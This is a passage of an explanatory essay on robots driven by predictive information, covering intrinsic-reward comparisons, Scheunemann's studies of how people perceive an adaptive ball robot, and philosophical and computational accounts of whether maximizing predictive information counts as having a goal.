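*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 24 intrinsic rewards in agents that otherwise used the same learning method. Each agent explored without a task and learned a world model, which predicts the results of the agent's actions. The researchers then tested how well a new controller could learn a task with this model. An objective therefore did well if it produced useful experience, even if the exploring agent looked aimless.

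The rewards fall into three families: curiosity, which favors prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress; entropy, which favors rarely visited states; and competence, which includes empowerment and skill discovery. Curiosity did best overall, but no single reward was best everywhere. On 25 tasks with simulated bodies, many agents did as well as ones that had trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the best agent reached 51% of that level before practicing the task. Many entropy and competence rewards that beat random exploration with simulated bodies brought no benefit in Craftax.

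The most successful reward in Craftax, called *Never Give Up*, multiplies how much a state differs from other recent ones by how unfamiliar it is over the agent's whole life. After 500,000 steps of task practice, an agent that had first explored with this reward scored 15.8. An agent without earlier exploration scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. More elaborate rewards weren't always better. Across nine settings, plain prediction error improved results by 17.7% on average, while a well-known refinement of it improved them by 12.8%. Neither setting resembled a noise screen, so these results don't remove that objection to prediction error.

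One-step PI belongs to none of the three families. It does not reward surprise or rare states and, unlike empowerment, it does not require the agent's choices to have an effect. We expect it to do poorly in this kind of test, because a robot can keep its PI high without visiting new states, but only an experiment could settle this.

A much smaller study, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), compares the behavior that three objectives produce in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent can see whether a source has food only when it is at that source, so it has to act on its beliefs. The maximum-occupancy agent explored widely and kept switching between the sources. Active inference agents, which minimize expected free energy, mostly stayed near one source, where they could both eat and keep their beliefs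 up to date. Agents that maximized empowerment behaved similarly. All three kinds of agent seek food, although only active inference includes an explicit preference, and that preference is just to avoid an empty energy store.

Both of these 2026 comparisons were done entirely in simulation. Keller and colleagues list transfer to real robots as future work, whereas the PI rule has already been used on real robots.

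## How people perceive a robot driven by predictive information

In 2018 and 2019, Marcus Scheunemann and several colleagues, most of them at the University of Hertfordshire, asked people what a robot driven by predictive information (PI) seemed to be trying to do. The researchers who tested the ring and Stumpy had not asked observers this. Scheunemann's group let people push a small ball-shaped robot around a table while the rule for raising PI adapted its controller, and then gave them questionnaires about the robot.

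People are bound to supply some of the purpose they see in such a robot, because they see purpose even in pieces of cardboard.

### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, used a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. The film has no faces, voices or captions.

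The psychologists showed it to 34 students and told them only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical version, two men fight over a woman, who hides indoors and later escapes with the weaker man. The one exception wrote about a triangle that enters and leaves a rectangle, though she was calling the triangle "he" by the end.

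A second group of 36 students had to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or in similar terms, and 33 said that the disc went into the rectangle for protection. The answers agreed remarkably well, but the students had been given leading questions, such as why the two triangles fought. Only the first group's responses show that people see purposes in the film without being prompted.

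Heider and Simmel also concluded that "the surrounding field determines the motive" viewers attribute to a shape. The disc and the large triangle enter the rectangle through the same door at different times, with much the same movement. Most viewers said the disc was hiding, because the triangles were fighting outside. Everyone who gave a reason for the large triangle's entry said it was going after the disc, probably because it chases the disc around the room in the next scene.

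When they ran the film backward for another 44 students, nearly all of them still saw people, but the stories varied much more. One viewer saw a prisoner escaping from an executioner, and another parents arguing over a child. In one scene, the small triangle and the disc move behind the large triangle. Four viewers said the pair was chasing it, and five said it was leading them. Their answer depended on what they already thought of the large triangle. Those who saw a chase tended to describe the large triangle as timid or guilty, while one of those who saw it leading took it for a businessman showing a house to customers.

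Viewers interpret even the original film in different ways. A lecturer who has often repeated the experiment informally reports in The Psychologist that some viewers see the large triangle as a violent father, while others see it as a harmless oaf harassed by tiny invaders.

Heider and Simmel planned every movement in the film, including the chase and the fight, even though the shapes themselves had no goals. The robot experiments differ because no one planned the path of a robot that runs on the PI rule.

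### The edge of the table

The robot in Scheunemann's experiments is a toy version of the *Star Wars* character BB8. A small two-wheeled vehicle inside a ball makes the ball roll, and a magnet holds a head on top, facing the direction of travel. The researchers chose a simple body because people might expect a humanoid to see and speak.

Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, report a preliminary study with 16 people, nearly all of them university staff or students. Each person spent about ten minutes with each of two versions of the robot. Both versions started with the same controller, which the PI rule had shaped during an earlier five-minute run. The rule kept adapting the controller in one version, while the controller stayed fixed in the other.

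The robot moved on a 180 by 120 centimetre table with a small hill, a pit and walls on three sides. The participant stood at the open side and had to keep the robot from rolling off. The robot's sensors measured its tilt, acceleration and rate of turning, so it could not detect the edge before falling off. The researchers told participants that the robot would explore its surroundings and asked them to work out its strategy, if it had one.

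The fixed robot mostly circled to the left and rarely came near the open side. The adaptive robot tended to roll straight ahead and came near the open side more often. Scheunemann and colleagues had expected participants to think the adaptive robot was approaching them. Only one participant wrote anything similar, suggesting that the robot might have been seeking attention.

*Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, 2020) quotes written comments from some of the other participants. One called the adaptive robot "a little suicidal". Another said it needed help "not to kill itself". A third also described it as suicidal, and the fixed robot as "less suicidal".

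If the table had extended another metre past its open side, the robot would have had the same readings and produced the same commands until it reached the old edge, and no one would have called it suicidal. The purpose these participants described depended on the drop, which did not affect the robot's behavior before it fell. They knew about the drop, and the researchers had given them the job of preventing a fall, so they judged the robot by whether it stayed on the table. Scheunemann writes that the setting caused people to "project a goal onto the robot".

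Participants might have attributed a different goal to the robot if it had been introduced differently. Scheunemann considers telling them that one side was open so that they could interact with the robot when it wanted attention. The same path toward the edge might then have seemed friendly. Viewers of the film similarly explained the disc's movement by what was happening around it.

There were only three such remarks, and "suicidal" may have been a joke. People also say that a car "refuses" to start without believing it made a decision. But the concern about falling probably affected more than these three answers. On average, participants rated the fixed robot as somewhat more intelligent, although only the adaptive robot could reliably get out of the pit. Only two people credited the adaptive robot with coping with the terrain. Seven wrote that it followed walls or edges. This may well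 describe its path, but it had no sensor for detecting walls at a distance.

None of the differences in the ratings was statistically significant. The 2019 paper still treats the difference in intelligence ratings as real because of its size, although a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about 24% of the time. The adaptive robot also scored higher on the Warmth scale. That difference was no more reliable, but the researchers based the hypothesis for their main study on it.

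### Participants as "robotologists"

For the main study, Scheunemann and colleagues switched to a round table, 91 centimetres across, with a low foam wall that kept the robot from going over the edge. The 24 participants no longer had a job beyond finding out whether two robots behaved differently, and they could nudge or block the robot using a wand tipped with a table-tennis ball. The researchers call this a "robotologist" design, because participants study the robot much as a naturalist studies an animal. It gives people a reason to watch and touch the robot without implying that the robot should do anything in particular.

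Each participant spent about five minutes with an adaptive robot and five with a fixed one, in random order, and filled in two standard questionnaires after each. In the first, which measures Warmth, Competence and Discomfort, participants rated how well certain words fit the robot on a scale from 1 to 7. The words for Warmth are happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate and emotional. In social psychology, warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can carry out what they intend) are the two main dimensions on which people judge each other.

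The second questionnaire uses five-point scales between opposites, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly". It measures Anthropomorphism (how humanlike the robot seems), Animacy (how alive it seems), Likeability, Perceived Intelligence and Perceived Safety. The researchers dropped Perceived Safety because the answers to its three questions were not consistent with one another.

They compared each person's two ratings with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the people who rated the fixed robot higher. If people rated the robots as equally warm overall, this sum, V, would be about 150 for 24 people, or somewhat less because the test leaves out anyone who gave both robots the same rating. For Warmth, V was 27.5. The effect size r puts the result on a common scale, where 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

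| Dimension | Adaptive minus fixed (95% interval) | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1–7) | 0.83 (0.33 to 1.33) | .007 | .555 |
| Competence (1–7) | 0 (−0.58 to 0.83) | .988 | .003 |
| Discomfort (1–7) | 0.25 (−0.42 to 1.25) | .287 | .217 |
| Anthropomorphism (1–5) | 0.90 (0.50 to 1.20) | .002 | .635 |
| Animacy (1–5) | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.25) | .002 | .636 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | .038 | .424 |
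| Perceived Intelligence (1–5) | 0.10 (−0.50 to 0.60) | .715 | .075 |

People found the adaptive robot warmer, as the researchers had predicted. They also found it more alive and more humanlike. The researchers had not predicted these two differences, which were larger than the difference in warmth. The result for Likeability is the least secure of the four, because with seven tests a p-value of .038 could easily arise by chance.

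### Two robots that differed in more than adaptation

Scheunemann and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the adaptation caused the difference in Warmth. They say the two robots were hard to tell apart by eye. They had set the adaptive robot's starting connections by hand so that both robots would begin with a slow forward roll.

Besides adaptation, the two robots differed in motor control and sensor input. The fixed robot's network sent a speed and a heading to the toy's built-in balancing program, which kept the robot upright and only let it drive forward. The adaptive robot's network set the speed of each wheel directly, so the robot could also reverse and wobble. Both networks received the robot's acceleration and rate of turning, but the fixed one also received its tilt, and the adaptive one its wheel speeds.

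Scheunemann reports that most participants chose the highest point on a five-point scale when asked how different the second robot was from the first. Their task may have made them alert to small differences, but a robot that can wobble and reverse is also easy to distinguish from one that can't, especially when someone pokes it.

This makes the Warmth result difficult to interpret. A robot that wobbles and reverses may seem more alive for that reason alone, and "organic" and "feeling", two of the six words for Warmth, are close in meaning to "alive". The researchers answer that in the preliminary study the fixed robot seemed slightly more alive while the adaptive one seemed warmer, so the two ratings don't always rise together. But neither difference was statistically significant.

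The researchers also treat the results for Competence and Perceived Intelligence as a success. They wanted the robots to seem equally competent, so that Competence would not influence Warmth, and the estimated differences are close to zero. But the intervals are wide, and the one for Competence includes a difference of 0.83 in favor of the adaptive robot, as large as the effect they found for Warmth. With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

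Contrary to the paper's inference, the similar Competence ratings don't show that participants assigned the robot different goals or none. Someone might think that one robot was trying to escape and the other was patrolling the wall, and rate both as fairly competent. The Warmth scale can't settle the matter either, because none of its words concerns what the robot is trying to do. The participants who called the robot suicidal gave it a purpose without saying anything warm about it, and a person could find a robot happy and social without having any idea where it was going.

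People judge each other's warmth partly by their intentions, so a higher warmth rating might mean that people sensed the robot was well disposed toward the person holding the wand. That would still be an attitude rather than a goal, such as reaching a place or bringing about a state. To learn which goals people attributed to the robot, the researchers would have had to ask them, as they did with open questions in the preliminary study and as Heider and Simmel did with their film.

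### A robot that replayed old changes

Scheunemann's thesis describes a further experiment, with 36 people, that corrects the main weakness of the earlier comparison. All the robots now controlled their wheels directly. The comparison robot's network was no longer fixed, and its connections changed exactly as they had in an earlier run of an adaptive robot. The robot still reacted to its sensors through the network, but the changes in the network were unrelated to what was happening at the time.

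A test of the rolling ring with timers would likewise keep the updating going but cut its link to the robot's present movement.

One of the two adaptive robots had the same sensors as in the main study. The other adaptive robot and the replay robot also had a sensor that estimated distance from the wand by Bluetooth signal strength, so these two robots differed only in how their networks changed.

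| Robot | Senses distance to the wand | Changes in the network | People who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | No | PI rule | 11 |
| Adaptive | Yes | PI rule | 13 |
| Replay | Yes | Copied from an earlier run | 7 |

Thirty-one people preferred one of the three robots, and the other five had no preference. Twenty-four of the 31 chose an adaptive robot, but two of the three robots were adaptive, so about 21 would be expected to choose one by chance.

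Participants rated every pair of these robots as more similar than the pair in the main study. An overall test found no evidence that the three differed in Animacy (p = .294) or Anthropomorphism (p = .439), the scales with the two largest effects in the main study. The test could have missed a small difference, but it probably would have detected one as large as before. The adaptive robot in the main study thus seems to have looked lifelike mostly because of how it moved or because its network kept changing, both of which were also true of the replay robot. People can apparently see a robot as alive even when its changes don't serve an objective.

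Warmth is the exception, as the three robots differed in the overall test (p = .032). *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge, 2020) analyzes the same experiment and reports that the adaptive robot with the Bluetooth sensor scored slightly but significantly higher on warmth than the replay robot. Since these two robots had the same motors and sensors, this difference is better evidence than the larger effect in the main study.

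Likeability shows a different pattern. People liked the adaptive robot without the Bluetooth sensor better than both other robots, including the other adaptive one. The sensor explains this more easily than the PI rule does.

The experiment supports the conclusion that people respond a little more warmly to a robot whose controller adapts to what they are doing at the time. It does not establish Scheunemann's stronger conclusion, that the adaptive robots seem warmer because they are intrinsically motivated. Nudging the adaptive robot changes its sensor readings and therefore its network, so the nudge can affect how the robot moves for some time afterward. Nudging the replay robot changes its movement only through the current readings. Homeokinesis or differential extrinsic plasticity would also tie changes in the network to the person's actions, and neither is a rule for raising PI. In the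 article on the main study, the researchers propose comparing the PI robot with one that is just as adaptive but not intrinsically motivated.

Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge also measured how strongly each rating was related to people's choice of robot. For each scale, they calculated the mutual information between a person's choice and the robot that person had rated highest, then divided it by the entropy of the choice. Knowing which robot someone found warmest removed about 18% of the uncertainty about their choice, and knowing which they found most competent removed about 13.5%. For the other scales, including Likeability, the reduction was 8% or less.

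The result for Competence surprised the researchers because the robot had no task at which it could succeed or fail. Perhaps participants imagined a task for it, since it is hard to judge one robot more competent than another without some idea of what it is supposed to be doing. Each person may have imagined a different task, which would also explain why Competence could be linked to individual choices when the average ratings of the robots hardly differed. But people may simply have given higher ratings to the robot they enjoyed most, and the questionnaires can't distinguish between these explanations.

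Scheunemann calls the adaptive robots "truly goal-directed" and the replay robot not goal-directed, but acknowledges that participants could not see this difference in any task. After watching and poking the robots for five minutes, participants found them about equally alive and equally intelligent. If raising predictive information counts as having a goal, it had little effect on what participants reported, whereas the table's open edge led some of them to think a robot wanted to die.

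## Whether maximizing predictive information counts as having a goal

Three people who watched Scheunemann's robot called it suicidal, which gave it a goal its programmers had not. Martius and colleagues, who developed the rule that the robot ran on, call such behavior goal-free. The case for their description comes down to a short argument:

1. A goal is an outcome that a system's behavior serves to bring about.
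2. The rule specifies no outcome in the world.
3. The robot doesn't represent an outcome or plan toward one.
4. So the robot has no goal.

Each premise faces a serious objection, and the step to the conclusion has a gap.

### Goals without an end point

Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated if someone does it "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence", a definition that Scheunemann and colleagues quote. Their example is a child playing with a puppy. The child isn't trying to train the puppy or earn money, but we wouldn't call the play aimless.

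Defining a goal as an outcome also leaves out goals of keeping things as they are. A guard who keeps a door shut has a goal all night but at no point has finally achieved it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which proposes a formal theory of agents that act on their own initiative, allows for such goals by defining an intention as having a "target or maintained condition", which the agent may try to bring about, preserve, avoid or respect. The definition also includes a priority, a condition for keeping the intention in force, a condition for ending it, and a set of permitted behaviors.

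A defender of the argument can accept a wider definition of this kind but will want to limit it. A lasting condition is a plausible goal only if the system's behavior tends to restore it after a disturbance. A planet keeps orbiting its star, but we don't call orbiting its goal. If a passing body shifts the orbit, nothing in the planet's motion brings the old orbit back. We then have to ask what, if anything, the robots restore.

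### An objective function as an abstract goal

One possible goal is high predictive information (PI) itself. The rule doesn't specify a place or posture, but a chess program has the goal of checkmate even though countless final positions qualify. Many different movements could likewise achieve high PI. PI depends on the world as well as the program, since the sensor readings come from wheels that slip and joints that sag. Der writes that under homeokinesis behavior emerges "as a by-product of satisfying the internal needs of the agent". Even if the robot's travels are only a by-product, satisfying those needs still looks like a goal.

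A defender can reply with two points from Martius and colleagues. First, their rule is local, since each update follows the slope of the time-local predictive information (TiPI) from the robot's current state. Second, the robot never settles at a maximum, because each gain in TiPI makes the present movement less stable until the movement disappears and the slopes change. For this reason they decline to call the process learning, which would end in a final behavior.

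Being local doesn't rule out a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, treats an amoeba that follows a stimulus as purposeful, although the amoeba doesn't anticipate where the source will move.

### Whether failing to settle removes a goal

Many systems with goals never settle. A thermostat keeps the room warming and cooling around its setting, and with a window open in winter, the room may never reach that temperature. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that is supposed to hit a moving light but overshoots whenever the light moves. The error makes it overshoot the other way, and the swings grow until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The patient still has the goal of drinking the water,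 even though it spills.

Settling doesn't show that a system has a goal, either. A ball settles at the bottom of a bowl without having one. The policies of the wheeled chains settled partly because the rule's steps shrank almost to nothing. By the end of a run, the rule would hardly have changed the policy even if someone had spoiled it. If settling determined whether a system has a goal, the chain would have one and the ring would not, although both rules raise a form of the same quantity. We would also have to say that one part of the single neuron has a goal and another doesn't, because its feedback strength C levels off near 1.2 while its bias h keeps swinging.

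A better reply is that the neuron's behavior does not keep the TiPI high. A thermostat measures the temperature and responds when it drops. The neuron's update formulas contain the reading, the command, C and h, but the program never calculates the TiPI. Each jump to the other state undoes the gain in TiPI, and the rule then leads the neuron to another jump.

This reply works only for programs that use PI in this way. In the planning framework of Biehl and colleagues, an agent can score whole plans by their PI and choose among them. Such an agent would tend to avoid movements that would lower its PI later, and it would be hard to deny that high PI was its goal.

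### Whose objective it is

Someone might accept that the objective is a goal but deny that it is the robot's, because people chose it. Scheunemann and colleagues come close to this view. They note that researchers often consider self-law-giving, a system's ability to make its own laws, necessary for true intrinsic motivation. They write that because people usually install robots' computational models of motivation, these motivations "are thus actually extrinsic". They use "intrinsic motivation" for their own robot only in a technical sense, to mean a model that imitates what organisms do.

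The PI objective is intrinsic in that it uses only signals available inside the robot, but people installed it, so it isn't intrinsic in the sense of a drive that originated in the robot. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when someone does something for its own satisfactions. That meaning doesn't clearly apply to a robot, because no one has shown that it finds anything satisfying.

Martius and colleagues consider an agent genuinely autonomous only if it varies its actions "exclusively by its own internal laws", so relying on a random-number generator makes it less autonomous. They call a search self-directed if a fixed function of the recent readings and the current parameters determines each change in the parameters. But an engineer could write such a function to steer a robot to its charging station. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the robot's laws, so a robot can be self-directed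 in this sense and still have a goal that someone else chose.

The origin of a drive is a poor guide to whether a system has a goal. Engineers install the target-seeking mechanism in a torpedo, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues call such a machine intrinsically purposeful. Hunger comes from evolution rather than choice, but hungry people still have the goal of eating. The origin does show that the designers' goal may differ from the system's. If engineers build a torpedo to sink ships by following engine noise, it may chase a noisy decoy instead of a ship.

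### Feedback toward a target

During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried without success to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to connect purposeful behavior with reducing the gap between a current state and an intended one. In the 1943 paper, a goal is a "final condition" in which the system reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. Signals from the goal correct the system's course, a process engineers call negative feedback.

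Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. Somewhat inconsistently, they also count a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is too fast for feedback to correct it.

A thermostat has a goal on this account, if we count a maintained temperature as a final condition. The gap between the room's temperature and the setting controls the heating.

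The vehicles of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg are a harder case. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) describes them as simple robots, the basis of thought experiments in Braitenberg's 1984 book. One kind has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and a motor runs faster when the sensor wired to it receives more light. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. Braitenberg called this fear. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns toward the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp, which Braitenberg called aggression.

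The crossed vehicle steers by negative feedback. A lamp to one side makes the two sensor readings differ, and the vehicle turns until they match. If someone moves the lamp, the vehicle's path bends toward the new position, so hitting the lamp is its goal by the 1943 definition. Whether the uncrossed vehicle has a goal is less clear. It usually ends up far from the lamp, but it doesn't correct toward any particular distance, and if the lamp is straight ahead, it may drive right into it.

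The crossed vehicle steers toward the lamp, although no program specifies reaching it and the vehicle has no plan to do so. An outcome can therefore govern behavior even if no one specified it and the system doesn't represent it. This leaves a gap in the argument against robot goals, because the second and third premises could both be true while the robot's dynamics still favor a particular outcome. Anyone defending the argument must also check whether the robot's behavior corrects itself toward any outcome.

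The single neuron's behavior does. Its bias changes by

Δh = −εγa

so it always pushes the output a toward zero. An engineer would recognize a form of integral control, with zero as the set point. Because C is above 1, zero is unstable and the output overshoots to the other side every time, like the machine that misses its light. In the long run, however, the bias stays within narrow limits, so forward and backward driving must roughly balance.

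Suppose someone pushes the robot so that its wheel keeps turning forward at 0.66. With C at 1.2, the bias normally falls to about −0.056 before the robot reverses, but during the push it sinks toward −0.79, where the command is zero. When the person lets go, the robot makes up for the push by driving backward for longer than usual, because the bias has to rise more than seven times as far as it normally does before the robot can go forward again.

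The robot's behavior restores this balance, although no one chose it as an objective. Each joint of the ring has a similar tendency, and its motor also pulls it toward a target position, which the next command replaces 0.04 seconds later. On a generous reading of the 1943 account, the ring contains 18 small goal-directed mechanisms, none of which has a goal involving the ring's location.

The account assigns no goal to the ring as a whole. The rule makes the loop amplify small deviations, which is positive feedback, and the ring has no final condition to reach. Rosenblueth and colleagues cite a clock as an orderly machine that people design for a purpose but that has no purpose of its own. An ideal clock also has the highest predictive information possible for its number of states.

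### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines intentional systems by how someone else predicts them. To predict a chess computer's moves, an opponent could trace its electrical states, which is the physical stance, or work through its program, which is the design stance. The opponent could also take the intentional stance, which is to assume that the computer has the goal of winning and knows where the pieces are, and then work out its best move. Dennett expects this stance to be useful when we have reason to think that a system's design is close to optimal and the other stances are impractical.

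The intentional stance also works for a thermostat. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives Dennett's description of one that has just turned on the heating: it noticed the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted to change that, and believed its switch would do so. But the design stance gives the same prediction with less effort. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) points out that the definition is broad, since any object qualifies if we can usefully predict its behavior by assuming it will act rationally.

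Bennett discusses a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals, and a physiologist is unlikely to find a mechanism that is common to all these behaviors and absent from the animal's other behaviors. The goal of getting food unifies them in a way that physiology does not. In a thermostat, one mechanism covers every case, so citing a goal does not unify the cases any further.

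Braitenberg's vehicles fail the unity condition for the same reason, but an observer who can't see the wiring may still need the intentional stance. In a review of Braitenberg's book, Shalizi explains its law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis" as meaning that it is easier to design a mechanism that does something than to figure out how nature does it.

To apply the stance to the ring, an observer first has to choose a goal. If the goal is to travel, the observer can correctly predict that the ring will turn back at a wall, but not that it will sometimes jump instead of rolling. If the goal is high PI, the observer predicts what an optimal design would do. At low noise, an optimal neuron would hover near zero instead of switching. Dennett allows us to lower our estimate of a chess computer that makes mistakes, but all the switching the observer sees in the neuron would count as a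 mistake.

Neither goal meets the unity condition, because the same two updates for C and h already produce the ring's rolling, climbing and jumping.

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact that observers can only make good guesses about, while interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. The ring is a useful test case for the same question about goals because its equations are public. Researchers who know the equations still disagree over the word "goal", so their disagreement doesn't come from a hidden fact about the mechanism.

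### Representations and organisms

On some accounts, a system has a goal only if it represents the outcome internally. *refinement of active inference agency ontology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes an argument that no one can form an intention to act without specifying the intended outcome fairly precisely. A thermostat's dial setting might count as such a specification, but the crossed vehicle has nothing comparable.

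The simulated humanoid has a forward model that predicts the next sensor reading. The prediction isn't a goal, because when it is wrong, the program corrects the model rather than the movement. The ring's motor commands are closer to goals, because each one specifies a position that the motor pulls the joint toward. But a command lasts for only one update, and the program doesn't derive it from any longer-term outcome.

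Other accounts look for the basis of goals in the organization of living things, as Barandiaran and Rama do in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. On an account of this kind, food matters to a bacterium because the bacterium falls apart without it. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, apply a similar standard to machines. They discuss enactive AI, which grounds meaning in an agent's own autonomy and therefore requires a "truly intrinsic value function", and they consider whether empowerment could help meet this requirement.

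The ring has nothing comparable at stake, because if its PI falls to zero, it lies still and undamaged. A robot that maximized PI over a long future would have a reason to stay intact, since a broken robot's readings stop changing. But it would protect itself to keep its readings varied and predictable, whereas an organism senses and moves in order to survive.

The self-maintenance requirement may be too narrow even for people. McGann, in *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, objects that the enactive literature has no account of goals that covers social and cultural activities as well as biological maintenance. Finishing a crossword, for instance, is a goal that has nothing to do with staying alive. So the ring's lack of self-maintenance doesn't show that it has no goal.

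| Account | Thermostat | Vehicle that turns toward light | Rolling ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback toward a target | Goal: the set temperature | Goal: reaching the lamp | No goal for the whole ring, brief targets for its joints |
| Intentional stance | Works, but adds nothing to the design stance | Useful to someone who can't see the wiring | Predicts the turns at walls, but not the jumping |
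| Internal representation | Perhaps the dial setting | None | Only the commanded joint positions |
| Self-maintaining organism | No goal | No goal | No goal |

### An intention inside the formula

One way of deriving the objective does mention intentions. As Zahedi and colleagues report, Ay and Zahedi (2013) gave a different motivation for PI, based on the mutual information between the next sensor reading and an "intention state", S̃, that the agent generates internally:

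I(S̃;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S̃)

If we put the current reading in place of the intention, this becomes the one-step PI.

In the single neuron, the motor command can play the part of the intention, because it is a target for the next speed. With C and h fixed, each reading produces its own command, and the next reading depends on the current one only through that command. The two therefore carry the same information about what comes next:

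I(A;S′) = I(S;S′)

So we can also read the neuron's one-step PI as a measure of how much its targets reveal about its next speeds.

But this quantity doesn't measure whether intentions succeed. Suppose an agent picks one of four readings, numbered 1 to 4, at random and always gets the one it picked. The mutual information is 2 bits. If it always gets the next number up instead (1 when it picks 4), the mutual information is still 2 bits, although every intention fails. If it picks the same reading every time and always gets it, the mutual information is zero. It would also be zero for a thermostat that held a room at exactly one temperature.

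In the linear loop, raising predictive information makes the robot try a wider range of commands but doesn't change the average size of the error between command and result. This is closer to an infant's babbling movements than to the pursuit of a particular aim.

### The designer's objective, the system's goal and the observer's description

People in this dispute use the word "goal" for three things. The designer's objective is what someone builds a system to achieve, or the quantity from which they derive its learning rule. The system's own goal is an outcome or lasting condition that the running system adjusts its behavior to reach or maintain. The observer's description is a purpose that someone attributes to the system to explain or predict its behavior.

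For a thermostat, the designer's objective, the goal observers attribute to it, and the state its behavior corrects toward are usually the same temperature. A clock has a designer's objective but no goal of its own. For the toy robot on the table, the three did not match. Scheunemann's objective was to raise predictive information (PI), but three participants described a robot that wanted to die. The robot's behavior didn't correct toward the table's edge, which it couldn't sense, and its rule took only local steps in PI.

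*Goal attributions in biology* examines whether statements about the goals of living things are literally true and, if not, whether they reflect anthropomorphic bias or are a valuable heuristic. An observer who thinks that the ring wants to get somewhere is wrong about the ring's own goals, but thinking so can still help them predict that it won't stay at a wall for long.

Martius and colleagues therefore don't contradict themselves when they call information gain their robots' sole objective and the behavior goal-free. In a thesis, Scheunemann calls robots that run on the same rule "truly goal-directed". This is correct if the goal is the designer's objective, but the robots' behavior doesn't show that high predictive information is a goal of their own.

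## What goal-inference methods conclude from such behavior

Several groups of computer scientists have tried to calculate a system's goals rather than argue about them. They start from a record of what the system did, sometimes before and after a change to its surroundings, and calculate which goal fits the record and how well. Four of these methods give different answers for a robot driven by predictive information (PI). The papers proposing them use proofs, small grid worlds and thought experiments, so everything below about PI-driven robots is inferred from the methods' definitions.

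### An illustration: twelve moves around a track

To compare the methods, suppose a robot moves on a circular track with four positions, numbered 1 to 4. At each step, it can stay, move forward or move back. A record of its behavior shows 12 forward moves in a row, or three laps. Like the four-state cycle in the first section, this record has a one-step PI of 2 bits, the maximum for four states.

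Suppose an observer guesses that the robot's goal is to move forward. A robot that pursued this goal without error would be certain to make these 12 moves. A robot that chose among the three moves at random would make them with a probability of (1/3)¹², or about 1 in 531,000. The record therefore favors the goal over random choice by

12 log₂ 3 ≈ 19.0 bits

The 12 forward moves support PI maximization almost as strongly as they support a forward goal. Twelve backward moves would also have the maximum PI of 2 bits. No other record of 12 moves reaches it, because a robot that can't jump over positions can only visit all four in a fixed order by circling in one direction. If a robot maximized the PI of the whole record, and nothing favored either direction, it would produce the all-forward record half the time. The PI hypothesis therefore beats random choice by 18.0 bits, one bit less than the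 forward goal does.

The missing bit specifies the robot's direction. If the starting conditions set the direction, as when noise first sends the single-neuron robot forward or backward, that bit is not evidence of a goal. An observer who considered "forward" and "backward" equally likely goals beforehand would also lose a bit, and could then not tell from the record whether the robot preferred a direction or maximized predictive information.

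A second run from a new start could help distinguish a preferred direction from the predictive information (PI) hypothesis. If the robot has a preferred direction, it should go forward again, but under the PI hypothesis the probability of this is only one half. Each further forward run therefore adds one bit of evidence for a preferred direction. A single backward run would rule out a preferred direction, unless the robot had changed its goal or made 12 mistakes.

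### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and searches for a reward function that the policy optimizes. The central difficulty is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell call degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. They suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible.

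A reward for each forward move explains the robot's recorded behavior on the track, but a reward for being at certain positions does not. If position 3 had the highest reward, the best policy would be to go there and stay, but the robot never stays anywhere. If rewards depend only on position, its behavior is optimal only when all four positions have the same reward, and then any other behavior is optimal too.

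Standard goal-inference methods can't identify predictive information (PI) as the robot's goal, because they assign a reward to each state or state-action pair, and PI is a property of the whole record. The closest substitute is a reward for moving in either direction. But a robot that picked a direction at random at every step would earn just as much reward, and its PI would be only 1 bit.

More observations can remove some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that an observer can identify the reward by watching an agent pursue it under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Their result assumes that the agent optimally pursues an objective that includes both the reward and the randomness of its own actions.

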